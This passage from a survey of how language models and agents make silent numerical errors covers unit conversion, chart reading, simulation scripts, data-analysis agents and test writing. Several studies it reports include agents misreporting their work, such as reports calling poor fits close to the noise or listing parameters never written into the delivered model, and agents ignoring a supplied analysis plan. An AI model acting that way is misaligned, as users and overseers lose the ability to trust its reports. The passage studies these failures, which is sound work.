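| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 99.6 | 69.9 |

Mistral Small 4 got about 3 percent of the original problems wrong, but it got at least one version wrong for 15 percent of the problems. The systems almost never gave the same wrong answer to every version of a problem.

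Mistral Small 4 solved 98 percent of the 1,000 problems in their original units but only 69.9 percent after the units were changed to smaller ones. Of its 301 errors after the change, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. In one problem, the model had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres. Such relabelling can't explain the 96 answers that were off by a factor of 10, because every conversion in the test has a factor of 100 or 1,000.

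Two templates produced 253 of the power-of-ten errors, nearly all of them. The model got 44 percent right on the template that multiplies a length by a number of pieces, and 61 percent on the one that takes a fraction of a container's capacity. It got 98 percent right when adding volumes and 94 percent when subtracting distances. The overall score of 69.9 percent therefore depends heavily on the mix of templates.

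Mistral Small 4 typically answered the converted problems in 11 tokens, which leaves almost no room for intermediate steps. The Qwen models typically wrote 170 to 200 tokens and got nearly everything right. Writing out the steps may have helped them, but the experiment did not vary answer length to test this.

### Correct answers marked as wrong

The scores in the table come from a second round of marking. The prompt specified a last line with the word "FINAL", a number and a unit, but not how to write the number. The marking program could read 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, the more common form of scientific notation. As a result, GPT-OSS-20B at first scored 1.7 percent on the problems with scientific notation, and Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5 percent. After a fixed set of formatting corrections, they scored 98.8 and 99.6 percent with the same program. Many of the Qwen models' remaining errors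 were answers that reached the length limit.

The answer "3630 meters" was in the correct format, and the program marked it wrong only because it had the right answer for comparison. A harness that checks only the format would reject the correct 1.494 × 10⁴ and accept the wrong "3630 meters".

*Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) found that some answers to chart questions were marked wrong even though they contained the right value, because the model had added a sentence, a unit or a percent sign.

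Some results for larger models call for caution. Ni reports that Gemini 3, with its reasoning set to the minimum, solved only 26.4 percent of a set of school-level word problems. That is surprisingly low for a model of its generation, and the answer format may be part of the reason. Comparisons within one test are more informative. On basic number tasks, accuracy fell when the numbers were longer, from 92.5 to 63.4 percent for Gemini 3, from 76.6 to 40.2 percent for GPT-5.4, and from 82.2 to 50.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 got 85.0 percent of the tasks with longer numbers right, but it used 21 times as many tokens and did slightly worse on those with short numbers.

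### Disagreement as a warning sign

Models rarely repeat the same wrong answer across all forms of a problem, so a user might ask the question in several forms and treat any disagreement as a warning. Like a metamorphic test, this doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* tested two versions of this check on 120 of its problems, with three answers to each. One version changed the form of the numbers, and the other only reworded the text around them.

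Changing the numbers raised 122 warnings in 1,200 trials, but 121 were false alarms because the method had chosen the correct answer. Rewording raised 15 warnings, all of them false alarms. Whenever all three answers agreed, they were correct, regardless of the method.

A likely reason for the false alarms is that the new form causes errors that the original did not. If a model can multiply 3.3 metres correctly but not 330 centimetres, a wrong answer to the second question is weak evidence that its answer to the first was wrong. The test also had very few errors to find, so it can't show which method would work better on harder problems. In this test, changing the numbers brought no measurable benefit and caused many more false alarms.

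### A change of unit halfway through

In a long task, an agent often has to continue from a number produced by an earlier step. *Fragile Thoughts* imitates this with school-level word problems. Each of 13 models received the first steps of a solution and had to finish it, once with the original steps and once with altered ones. The test used 100 problems for each type of alteration.

In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the model must find the total in hours. The original steps give 240 minutes, and the altered ones give 14,400 seconds. Both are correct, so the model only has to divide by the right number for the unit. Another type of alteration puts a false calculation in a step, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost.

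| Model | Loss after a unit change | Loss after a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 33 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | none |
| Average of all 13 | 9 | 18 |

False calculations did more harm on average than unit changes, but the larger models mostly recovered from them. Unit changes did less harm to small models, but the losses shrank less as model size increased. With only 100 problems, however, the larger models differ by only a handful of answers. Only the losses of Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini after a unit change were statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini's only at a lenient threshold.

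Some of the measured loss may not be error, because many questions don't specify a unit for the answer, so a model that correctly continued in seconds could be marked wrong. Also, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the altered steps with the new units, which may have made them easier for that model to follow.

One possible reason for unit errors is that models don't always convert quantities to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested models on comparisons such as 110 centimetres and 1.2 metres. The models did worse when the two quantities were close together. Their errors suggested that they used the size of the number and the size of the unit as separate clues instead of converting first. When the researchers manipulated these clues inside the models, the answers shifted accordingly. This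 shortcut works for 5 centimetres and 3 metres but is less reliable when the quantities are nearly equal.

### Few unit errors in a physics test

An earlier test, *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found hardly any unit errors. It gave 18 models 520 calculation problems about the physics of solids and liquids, up to graduate level. The best model, Grok 4, solved fewer than a third. GPT-4o sorted the other 17 models' wrong answers by cause and found 49 unit or dimension errors among about 6,500 errors, with between zero and six per model. Misused physical concepts were by far the most common cause.

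These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. The models also had fewer chances to make unit mistakes because they were instructed to answer with a formula that used only the symbols in the question, which often requires no unit conversion. GPT-4o may also have classified some unit mistakes as mathematical errors. When Wang and colleagues used it to grade answers, its grades correlated only moderately with those of experts (0.56).

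The low counts therefore don't contradict the results for Mistral Small 4. A model can handle units correctly in a derivation and still make a mistake when a question gives a length in centimetres and the answer must be in metres.

### Copying numbers from text and images

In the copying test by Haque and colleagues, no model completely reproduced 300 or more long decimals, but most of the models were already old. Many of the failures were also easy to notice, because in 57 percent of the attempts with 500 numbers, the code contained none of the numbers.

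Current models seem to copy ordinary tables well. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that collects published results automatically, and reports that copying numbers is no longer a problem for 2026 models. In one example checked by hand, every extracted value was in the source paper. But the models disagreed about which rows to extract, and some left out method variants that belonged in the collection. Choosing the wrong rows can also cause a silent error, such as a wrong average computed from correctly copied numbers.

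Models can read numbers less accurately from images than from text, and a high score for transcribing words can hide these errors. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests converting text into an image before the model reads it, as a defence against malicious instructions. On one set of tasks, models transcribed at least 97 percent of the words in the images correctly. But for items that contain digits or belong to addresses, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100 percent with text to 92.7 percent with images, and GPT-5.4 nano's fell to 92.5 percent. In long strings of digits, models swapped digits, repeated parts or wrote the wrong number of zeros.

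*DiploMat* found that open models correct false handwritten sums as they transcribe them, and newer commercial models do too. GPT-6 Luna corrected sums in 31 of 900 readings, when its ordinary misreadings would account for about four. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 corrections, against an expected 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, against an expected 2.9, but it misread so few digits that chance could explain the difference. The open models almost never changed the same sums when they received them as typed text. On photographs of real handwritten solutions, the open models replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7 to 32 percent of readings.

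### Reading values from charts

Many papers show results only as charts, so an agent that needs the numbers has to estimate them from the image. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,119 questions about figures from biology preprints. For each question, the models had to read one value, such as the height of a bar. The correct values came from the preprints' own published data tables.

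GPT-5.6 Sol did best, coming within 5 percent of the true value on 87.5 percent of the questions and within 2 percent on 73.8 percent. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 5 were 77.1 and 60.2 percent. Every model gave a number for every question, so a user could not tell accurate readings from inaccurate ones. Zhang and colleagues chose large, uncrowded marks where they could, so less legible figures would probably lead to more errors.

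Models repeatedly made two types of mistake. They tended to report the nearest labelled value on the axis. In one chart, a bar reached 4.99 but the last label was 4, and eight of the 16 models answered 4. They also had trouble with logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the midpoint between 100 and 1,000 is 316, not 550. One model read 300 where the true value was about 253. That error covers 7 percent of the distance between 100 and 1,000 on the axis, but it makes the value 19 percent too large.

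A misread axis label can do more damage. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), which describes a system for collecting materials data, reports that 83 percent of the values the system extracted from figures were accurate. In one error, the model misread the multiplier printed in small type beside an axis. A wrong multiplier multiplies every value from that axis by the same factor, so the values remain consistent with one another.

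Results also depend on chart type. In *PlotPick* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.9 percent on six common types and 71.8 percent on twelve others. The researchers found mistakes in the test's reference data for eight figures after noticing that several models' answers differed from it.

When a model extracts a whole chart, it may also invent points. In a breakdown of GPT-5.1's results, *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) attributed 22.8 percent to wrong values and 10.1 percent to data points that were not in the chart. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) tested five models on crowded scatter plots and found that points late in the output matched real ones less often than early points did.

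To check whether the late points were less accurate only because they came from harder parts of the charts, Goel and colleagues mirrored artificial charts so that the content that had come last came first. In all five models, the same content was less accurate when written late. In long outputs, models also copied earlier data series, produced regular grids of points, and placed points in empty areas. Someone who checks only the first few rows of such a table would overestimate its accuracy.

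### Leaving the conversion to code

Code can copy and convert numbers exactly, but it needs the right input. Zhang and colleagues gave 500 questions to the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5. When given a paper's text and figures, the agent came within 5 percent of the true value on 90.0 percent of the questions. It usually enlarged the chart and wrote code to measure pixel positions. When given the data tables instead of the figures, it got 97.4 percent right at about a quarter of the cost.

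The typical error in accepted answers was also smaller with tables (0.001 percent) than with figures (0.39 percent). Without tools, the same model had scored 74.4 percent on the full set of chart questions, but the question wording and image resolution also differed, so the gap does not measure the benefit of code.

A conversion can also go wrong when the model and a program share the work. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a figure that showed the square of a quantity, while the repository needed the quantity itself. Sometimes both the model and the program took the square root, and sometimes neither did. The model had read the figure correctly, but the results were wrong by about eight orders of magnitude.

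The researchers then required the model to return the values as plotted and name the quantity, and had the program take the square root. The error for that paper fell to about 10 percent. Because the model might still convert a value before returning it, the program also checks whether the value's size is plausible for the named quantity. This check works well here because squaring a very small number makes it far smaller. It would not reliably detect a confusion between metres and feet, which differ only by a factor of about three.

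None of these experiments tests one model on the same conversions with and without code, so they can't show how many unit errors code prevents. With code, Mistral Small 4 would not have had to do the arithmetic in the board problem itself, but it would still have had to write the line that divides by 100.

### Files, tools and longer tasks

Most of these tests give the number and its unit together in the question. An agent, though, may have to find the number in one file and its unit in another, pass the value to a tool that accepts only a number without a unit, and use the result many steps later. A model that correctly converts centimetres to metres when asked may still not notice that the values in a file need converting.

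*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real work by giving models data files and letting them run Python code. One part of the test alters the files in twelve ways that leave the correct answer unchanged, one of which converts a column to another unit and updates its label. Models then failed between 9.1 percent (Claude Sonnet 5) and 37.0 percent (the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B) of the questions they had answered correctly before the alterations. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2 percent. These figures combine all the alterations, and some of the failures may be due to chance, since a model can also fail an unchanged question on a second attempt.

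Adding rows explicitly labelled as non-observations was the most damaging alteration for every model. Code does not prevent this error, because it calculates an exact average of whatever rows the model selects. In another part of the test, Shi and colleagues put contradictory values for the same fact into the files or gave two different columns the same heading. The models should have pointed out the conflict or asked for clarification, but they almost always answered without mentioning it.

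## Tests of agents that run simulations and analyse data

In 2026, several research teams tested agents on complete tasks, which required them to choose commands, set options and pass data between programs. The teams compared the results with known answers, usually over repeated runs. Silent errors appeared in roughly 10 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the task and what the teams counted. Most of these errors came from a wrong option, a wrong selection of data or a misunderstood convention, and few came from a wrong unit.

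### Wrong options in molecular dynamics scripts

Park and colleagues built Paimon, a system in which one language model plans a simulation and hands parts of it to other agents, each operating one scientific program. They first tested the agent that writes input scripts for LAMMPS. It ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and could look up commands in the official manual. The harness had LAMMPS check each script's syntax before submission, so every submitted script was syntactically valid.

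In one task, the script had to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. Only 1 of 100 scripts did this correctly. The other 99 misused an option called "com", for centre of mass. A simulated liquid can drift as a whole, and this drift should not count as movement of the ions, so the instructions told the agent to remove it from the system. The agent apparently assumed "com" would do this. But the option subtracts the average movement of the selected atoms, here only the lithium ions, so it also removes some of their real movement. If ten ions move independently, for example, the mean squared distance comes out 10 percent too low. The run finishes normally, and few readers would question the number.

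In a second task, the script had to record the heat flow through a material, from which researchers calculate its thermal conductivity. The agent got 42 percent of the scripts right. Its most frequent mistake was to leave out the "virial" option. LAMMPS uses the stress on each atom in this calculation, and the option limits that stress to the part that comes from forces between atoms. Without the option, the stress also includes a part from the atoms' motion, which the formula already counts elsewhere.

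The third task, depositing copper atoms on a surface, was the hardest, and none of the scripts passed. But the main mistake caused a visible error. The agent put the new atoms in a region that LAMMPS does not allow, because the manual explains the restriction on a different page from the one about regions.

Park and colleagues then added an "annotator", a stronger model that marks the relevant passages in each manual page. This raised the share of correct scripts from 1 to 66 percent for lithium, from 42 to 72 percent for heat flow and from 0 to 19 percent for copper. So the information was in the manual, but the agent had overlooked or misread it. They also added a "critic", a pair of GPT-5 models that review a script before the agent can submit it. This raised the heat-flow result to 95 percent, because the critic found the missing option by comparing the script with the manual. The copper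 result rose to 34 percent, and to 64 percent when all the models were GPT-5.4.

A low success rate is less dangerous when the errors are obvious. Experts examined five scripts from each set-up. All five from the original lithium set-up contained silent errors, so each would have given the user a believable but wrong number. Of the five copper scripts written with GPT-5.4, two contained obvious errors and none contained silent ones.

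### Complete simulations of a battery electrolyte

The full lithium task has five stages, from mixing the molecules in the right proportions to calculating the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the ions spread. One run takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor, so Park and colleagues used stored results to test many runs. They gave an agent the stored result for each stage it set up correctly, and stopped the run if it set one up incorrectly. With the models' reasoning effort set to low, the basic system finished 29.7 percent of 300 runs correctly. Three additions to the system raised this to 74.7 percent, and more reasoning raised it to 90.0 percent.

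The first addition was a "file contract", which requires each agent to save its results in a common format along with the information needed to interpret them. One example is whether a file records an atom's position inside the simulated box or the full distance it has travelled. The two differ because an atom that leaves the box on one side re-enters on the other, and an agent that confuses them will calculate the wrong diffusion coefficient. The contract had the largest effect in the fourth stage, where the misread log file described earlier had caused failures. The share of runs that passed this stage rose by about 30 percentage points, and errors in the handover between agents disappeared.

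The critic directly reduced plausible wrong answers. Among runs that reached the last stage, the share that gave a wrong diffusion coefficient within a factor of two of the right one fell from 17.8 percent to 7.5 percent. The third addition, records of earlier successful runs, helped the agents a little at every stage.

Park and colleagues then ran the complete simulation 30 times with the file contract and the critic. Experts judged what the user would have received:

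| Set-up | No error | Benign error | Silent error | Loud error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several cooperating agents | 22 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One agent | 17 without a serious error | – | 12 | 1 |

Four of the eight runs with errors were the ones mentioned earlier that stopped before the result had converged. The agents had instructions to extend the simulation until the result converged, but they cited the user's request for a "quick" run. The experts counted the error as benign in the three runs whose reports warned the user, and as silent in the fourth.

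The one-agent set-up used GPT-5 with the same expert instructions and tools. Its only loud error was a unit-conversion mistake that gave a physically impossible diffusion coefficient. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 4 against 12 silent errors only about one time in 25. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that several agents are better than one. Park and colleagues say that a better single agent is possible, and theirs used only about half as many GPT-5 output tokens as the multi-agent set-up.

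### Conventions in a cosmology program

*Plausible but Wrong*, by Rawat and Flek, tested whether an agent does better when it can read a program's documentation. The study used CMBAgent, an open-source research system for cosmology, on 14 tasks with CAMB. This program calculates the expected pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Each of three set-ups attempted each task ten times, which makes 420 trials:

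| Set-up | Trials with output of the right form | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The language model alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the accuracy of the settings by the accuracy of the resulting curve. All three set-ups used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024, so the scores are poor evidence of how current agents would do. The types of failure are more informative. The model alone mostly failed visibly, with no usable output in about 91 percent of trials. CMBAgent without documentation failed this way much less often, but in about 47 percent of its trials it used mostly correct settings and still produced an inaccurate curve.

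With documentation, CMBAgent scored close to 1 on most tasks but nearly 0 on two. One of these involved calculating the strength of the radiation pattern at different angular scales, which cosmologists label with a number ℓ. By default, CAMB multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, a convention that makes the curves easier to read. The task required the values without this factor, which CAMB returns only if the user sets the "raw_cl" option. Most trials did not set it. The factor is about 1,600 at ℓ = 100 and about 160,000 at ℓ = 1,000, and *Plausible but Wrong* gives the resulting error as roughly 100,000. A unit check would not reveal the error because both versions have the same unit, but a cosmologist who compared the curve with a published one would probably notice it.

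In the other task, CMBAgent correctly calculated an efficiency for every angular scale but then averaged them into a single number, although the task required a curve. The documentation explained neither point.

CMBAgent also attempted four research problems, five times each. In one, it estimated the amount of dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the galaxy's rotation speed. The five estimates ranged from 10 billion to about 8 trillion times the mass of the sun, and none was close to the published value of just under 1 trillion. Three also implied an unrealistic distribution of the dark matter. No report warned about this, and a user who ran the analysis only once would not have seen how much the answers varied.

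In another problem, CMBAgent estimated the expansion rate of the universe from the distances of supernovae. The prompt explicitly asked for this estimate, so *Plausible but Wrong* is unfair to criticise the agent for adding it without authorisation. The paper also objects that these data cannot determine the expansion rate, and that the estimate merely reflected the range of 50 to 90 that the agent had assumed. The agent's failure was not saying that the estimate was uninformative.

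In a third problem, about the sizes of planets, one trial reported that the relation between mass and size changes at a mass of "log" 4.94. The researchers could not compare this with the other results. If it is a natural logarithm, the mass is about 140 times Earth's, close to the published 127, so the value may have been correct but reported without the logarithm's base.

### Poor fits and shared wrong values

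Many scientific tasks have no single right number, so the agent has to judge whether its result is good enough. Frochte and Schmidt (2026) studied this judgement in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*. They gave coding agents a description of a device, such as a motor with a flywheel, and measurements of its behaviour. The agents had to simulate the device in Modelica, a language for modelling physical systems, and adjust the simulation's parameters until its curves matched the measurements.

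The measurements for four of the devices came from hidden simulations with random noise added, and the task stated how large the noise was. A correct model's error should therefore be about as large as the noise. Frochte and Schmidt accepted errors of up to √2 (about 1.41) times the noise. They tested 16 language models, nine of which met this limit at least once. Of the 138 runs these nine made on the four devices, 80 succeeded and 58 failed.

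In 39 of the 58 failures, the error was above the limit on the very measurements that the agent had used to adjust the parameters. The typical error was 3.6 times the noise. The agents could have found this out by dividing one number they had by another, and most of them did notice something. Of the 38 runs that ended with a report:

- 23 reports mentioned that the error was too large or that the model had a limitation.
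- 10 described the fit as close to the noise, although their own numbers contradicted this.
- 4 gave the numbers without comment.
- 1 gave errors that were smaller than the delivered model really had.

So at most 15 of these poor fits were silent. The original instructions also did not state the limit that applied. In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt reran some of the model and task combinations that had failed most often. None of the nine runs with the original instructions succeeded, but 13 of 24 did when the instructions stated the limit. In those 24 runs, no agent reported that a poor fit was close to the noise.

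Different language models often arrived at the same wrong value. On a task with a spring and a weight, eight runs with three models estimated a mass that was 1.04 to 1.06 percent too low. On a task with a sled, eight runs with models from four companies missed the mass by 2.47 to 2.64 percent. Two of those runs agreed to four significant digits, although one used a model with 28 billion parameters and the other a model with 1.6 trillion.

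The common cause was how the agents filled in the input data between recorded points. The force on the device changed in sudden steps, but the file recorded it only at regular intervals. The agents joined the recorded points with straight lines, which turned each step into a ramp and so delayed it slightly. Changing the mass compensated for only part of the delay. With this distorted input, even the true parameters gave errors of at least 2.1 times the noise on the first task and 6.2 times on the second. On these two tasks, 17 of the 22 runs with poor fits used plain straight lines, and none of the 38 successful runs did.

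The models worked separately but made the same mistake, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programmers. This limits what a user can conclude when two models agree. Here the poor fit was a better warning than comparing the models would have been.

A model can also fit the data well and still be wrong. One agent's model of a battery-driven motor matched every measurement to within 1.03 times the noise, yet it took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and gave out 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The agent had fitted two separate constants, 1.158 and 0.614, for the torque that a current produces and the voltage that the rotation produces, but in this type of motor a single constant determines both. Wrong values for the battery voltage, resistance and inductance compensated exactly, so no further measurement of current and speed could have exposed the error. A unit check would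 also have missed it, because the two constants have the same unit, but an energy balance revealed it immediately. Of the 68 models that convert between electrical and mechanical power, only this one failed the energy balance test.

Reports did not always match the delivered files. In one run, the report listed parameters within a tenth of a percent of the true values, but the agent had never written them into the model. The file still contained the starting guesses, and its error was 750 times the noise.

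### Wrong selections and joins in data analysis

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. They used three benchmarks totalling 1,054 tasks, many of them about finance, the environment or medicine. DS-STAR scored zero in 580 runs, and in 405 of these (70 percent) it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any problem.

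In one task, the agent had to place two top-five lists side by side. It combined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the program paired every row of one list with every row of the other and produced a tidy table with 25 rows instead of 5.

Yan and colleagues built a harness called RADAR to make such errors visible. The agent first receives a survey of the files, which records where each piece of information came from and whether the survey covered all or only part of each file. The agent then has to submit each step in a structured form that names its inputs, and the harness checks the step against the information it has about the data. It rejects the combination of the two lists until the agent specifies how to match the rows. It also rejects a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", but only if it has a complete list of the column's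 values, because a sample could miss rows that contain "United States".

Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, and tasks without an answer fell from 84 to 24. Both parts of the harness contributed. There were 377 silent errors without the checks, and 409 without the survey, about as many as with DS-STAR.

Among delivered answers, errors in combining or transforming data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent, but errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent and remained the most common kind. A program can detect a join with no matching condition, but it usually can't determine whether the question was about all customers or only the active ones. Yan and colleagues examined only runs that scored zero, so they did not count silent errors in answers that received partial credit.

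*OmicsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in the analysis of biological data. The most common failure, with every combination of model and harness, was to return far more or far fewer results than the task required. Agents also replaced the requested criterion with their own. One tested only a list of genes it had written itself instead of the whole dataset. In a smaller share of failures, 3 to 15 percent, agents used prior knowledge in place of the data. Made-up or placeholder output accounted for 20 percent of Grok 4.3's failures, compared with at most 7 percent for any other combination.

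*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses in which some results are invalid and the agent should stop rather than draw a conclusion. For instance, an engineer should not use readings from a faulty gauge to calculate how reliably a machine meets its specifications. Experts read a sample of the final reports and estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47 percent of the points where they should have stopped. The sample was small, so the uncertainty is large, from 31 to 61 percent.

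The same experts found that an error in the trace doesn't always reach the report. They examined 32 cases in which an agent had taken the wrong path at such a point. In 17, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action in its report. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute.

### Repeated errors in a clinical analysis

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had an agent redo a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three forms: a chat window, a coding tool and a more independent desktop assistant. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the last nine it carried out a plan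 it was given. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 produced results.

The agent's estimates of the median time until vision improved or declined were almost identical in every run and matched the published analysis. Its errors were in the details of the code.

In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, the agent included 5,794 eyes in the first analysis instead of 5,978. It dropped 184 eyes because it used a strict inequality where the original study included the boundary value. All six chat and coding runs made the identical error, although they were separate sessions. When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the study without giving it any files, it recalled the published number of 5,978, but it did not question its own count. These runs still found nearly the same relation between early vision and later improvement, so the error had little effect on the main result.

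The published study gives a hazard ratio of 1.434 for every five additional letters that a patient can initially read on an eye chart. This means that patients who could read five more letters reached good vision at a 43 percent higher rate. Five runs reported 1.075 instead because they calculated the ratio for a single letter. The two numbers agree, since 1.075 to the fifth power is about 1.44, but a reader who expects the usual five-letter scale would think the effect was much weaker.

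Wu and colleagues gave the agent a plan that excluded the number of injections from the formula and explained why. All eight completed runs with this plan included the variable anyway. The hazard ratio was 12 to 15 percent too low in four of these runs and close to the published value in the other four. One of the agent's own two best plans also excluded the number of injections, but the code then included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329.

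In one run, the agent wrote its analysis in Python instead of R, the language of the original study. It divided the patients' histories into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. This raised the concordance, a measure of how well the model predicts which patients reach an outcome first, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the analysis looked better than the correct one. In the same run, the agent also reversed the direction of another result. It wrote in its summary that patients with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical instead of checking it.

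Repeating an analysis would have exposed some of these errors but not others. The hazard ratios with the supplied plan and the estimates for the galaxy varied from run to run, so a careful user would have noticed a problem. The number with 184 eyes missing would have been the same each time, and so would have looked well confirmed.

None of the original runs tested whether the data met the assumptions of the statistical method. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such tests, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. The tests showed that the published analysis had violated an assumption, so matching its numbers does not guarantee a sound analysis. The study covers one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned.

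### Comparing the rates

The table lists the rates of silent errors from these studies, together with the result for the simulation platform MOOSE described earlier.

| Task and system | What counts as a silent error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium diffusion, several agents | Experts judged the delivered result wrong, with no sign of a problem | 4 of 30 runs (13%) |
| Lithium diffusion, one agent | The same | 12 of 30 runs (40%) |
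| Cosmology program, no documentation | Mostly correct settings but an inaccurate curve | About 47% of 140 trials |
| Models of devices | Poor fit to the agent's own data that the report did not mention | 15 of 138 runs (11%) |
| Data analysis with DS-STAR | Normal-looking answer with a score of zero | 405 of 1,054 tasks (38%) |
| Data analysis with RADAR | The same | 289 of 1,054 tasks (27%) |
| Eye clinic data | Main hazard ratio at least 7 percent off | 5 of 16 runs that gave one (31%) |
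| Multi-stage analyses | Report acted on invalid evidence | 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped |
| MOOSE input files | File ran but differed from the expert's version of the problem | 41 to 60% of files that ran |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the studies counted different things. The rate for the device models is 11 percent if only unmentioned poor fits count, but 42 percent if every failed run counts. The eye clinic rate would rise from 5 of 16 runs to 12 of 17 if runs with missing or extra patients also counted, even though the missing patients hardly changed the result. The MOOSE rate excludes files that crashed and would be lower if it included them.

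Researchers also disagree about what "silent failure" means. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) defines it as a failure with no explicit error, including incomplete output and runs that time out without producing anything meaningful. By that definition, some of the 84 tasks that DS-STAR left unanswered might be silent failures, although a user would notice the missing answer.

The share of failures that are silent is easier to compare, since it depends less on how hard the tasks are. It was 70 percent for DS-STAR. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, attributes 28.2 percent of zero-scoring runs to timeouts and 3.4 percent to refusals or harness faults. In the remaining 68 percent or so, the agent ran the software and delivered its files but violated a conservation law, stopped before the calculation had converged or got the chemistry wrong. Some of these failures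 may not have been silent, since the agent may have mentioned a problem in its report. Even so, a harness that checks only for crashes and missing files would miss most of the failures in both cases.

### How often units were at fault

Few of the errors in these studies were mistakes in units. Park and colleagues mention one, which was easy to notice, and Frochte and Schmidt describe none. The closest case in the clinical study was the hazard ratio per letter, which was correct for the unit the agent had chosen. The recurring errors were wrong options, such as "com", "virial" and "raw_cl", and wrong choices of data, such as the missing eyes or the unmatched lists. Unit errors were also rare in *CMPhysBench*, an earlier physics test.

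How the researchers classified errors may be part of the explanation. Yan and colleagues sorted errors into five categories: selection, transformation, calculation, output and unsupported data. A wrong unit could belong to several of these, so their results can't show how often agents got units wrong.

The tasks also gave agents much of the information they needed. In the basic version of the lithium test, the analysing agent's instructions included the units LAMMPS used. The components in Modelica's standard library declare the units of their parameters, and the clinical data came with a dictionary that explained each column. These studies hardly tested what happens when such information is missing or wrong, which is how the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter began. The cosmology task came closest, because its documentation did not explain which scale the output should have, and agents used the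 wrong one in most trials.

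## Experiments on checking an agent's numerical work

The critic that Park and colleagues added to their simulation agents and the runtime checks in RADAR reduced silent errors, but many remained. Other researchers have run experiments on checking itself. In one study, agents submitted 926 programs for engineering calculations, and 249 were wrong even though the agents had run some kind of check on each of them. Results were better when something other than the agent supplied the test or did the calculation.

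### Writing programs and writing tests

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 language models 17 programming tasks that used the finite element method, the technique behind the Sleipner calculations. The programs had to model, for example, metals that deform permanently, thin plates that bend and structures that vibrate. Each language model attempted each task five times, writing the program in one reply without running it. An attempt succeeded if the program's results matched those of a reference program on every prepared input.

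Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1 percent of its programs correct. In a separate part of the study, the models wrote tests for such programs, working from a short description of what each test should cover. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected all the faulty programs prepared for it. On average, 49.9 percent of Fable's tests did both.

| Model | Correct programs (%) | Successful tests (%) |
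|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1 | 49.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 36.5 |

The two columns measure different things, so a model's rank in each is more informative than the gap between its two percentages. Fable ranked first at programming but eighth at testing. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs little more than half the time but ranked third at testing.

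The results also vary by task. Fable wrote correct plate-bending programs in all ten attempts at the two easier versions, but none of its tests for those versions succeeded. With the Specht element, a triangular building block for modelling thin plates, all of its tests succeeded, but only two of its five programs were correct.

### Why agents accepted wrong programs

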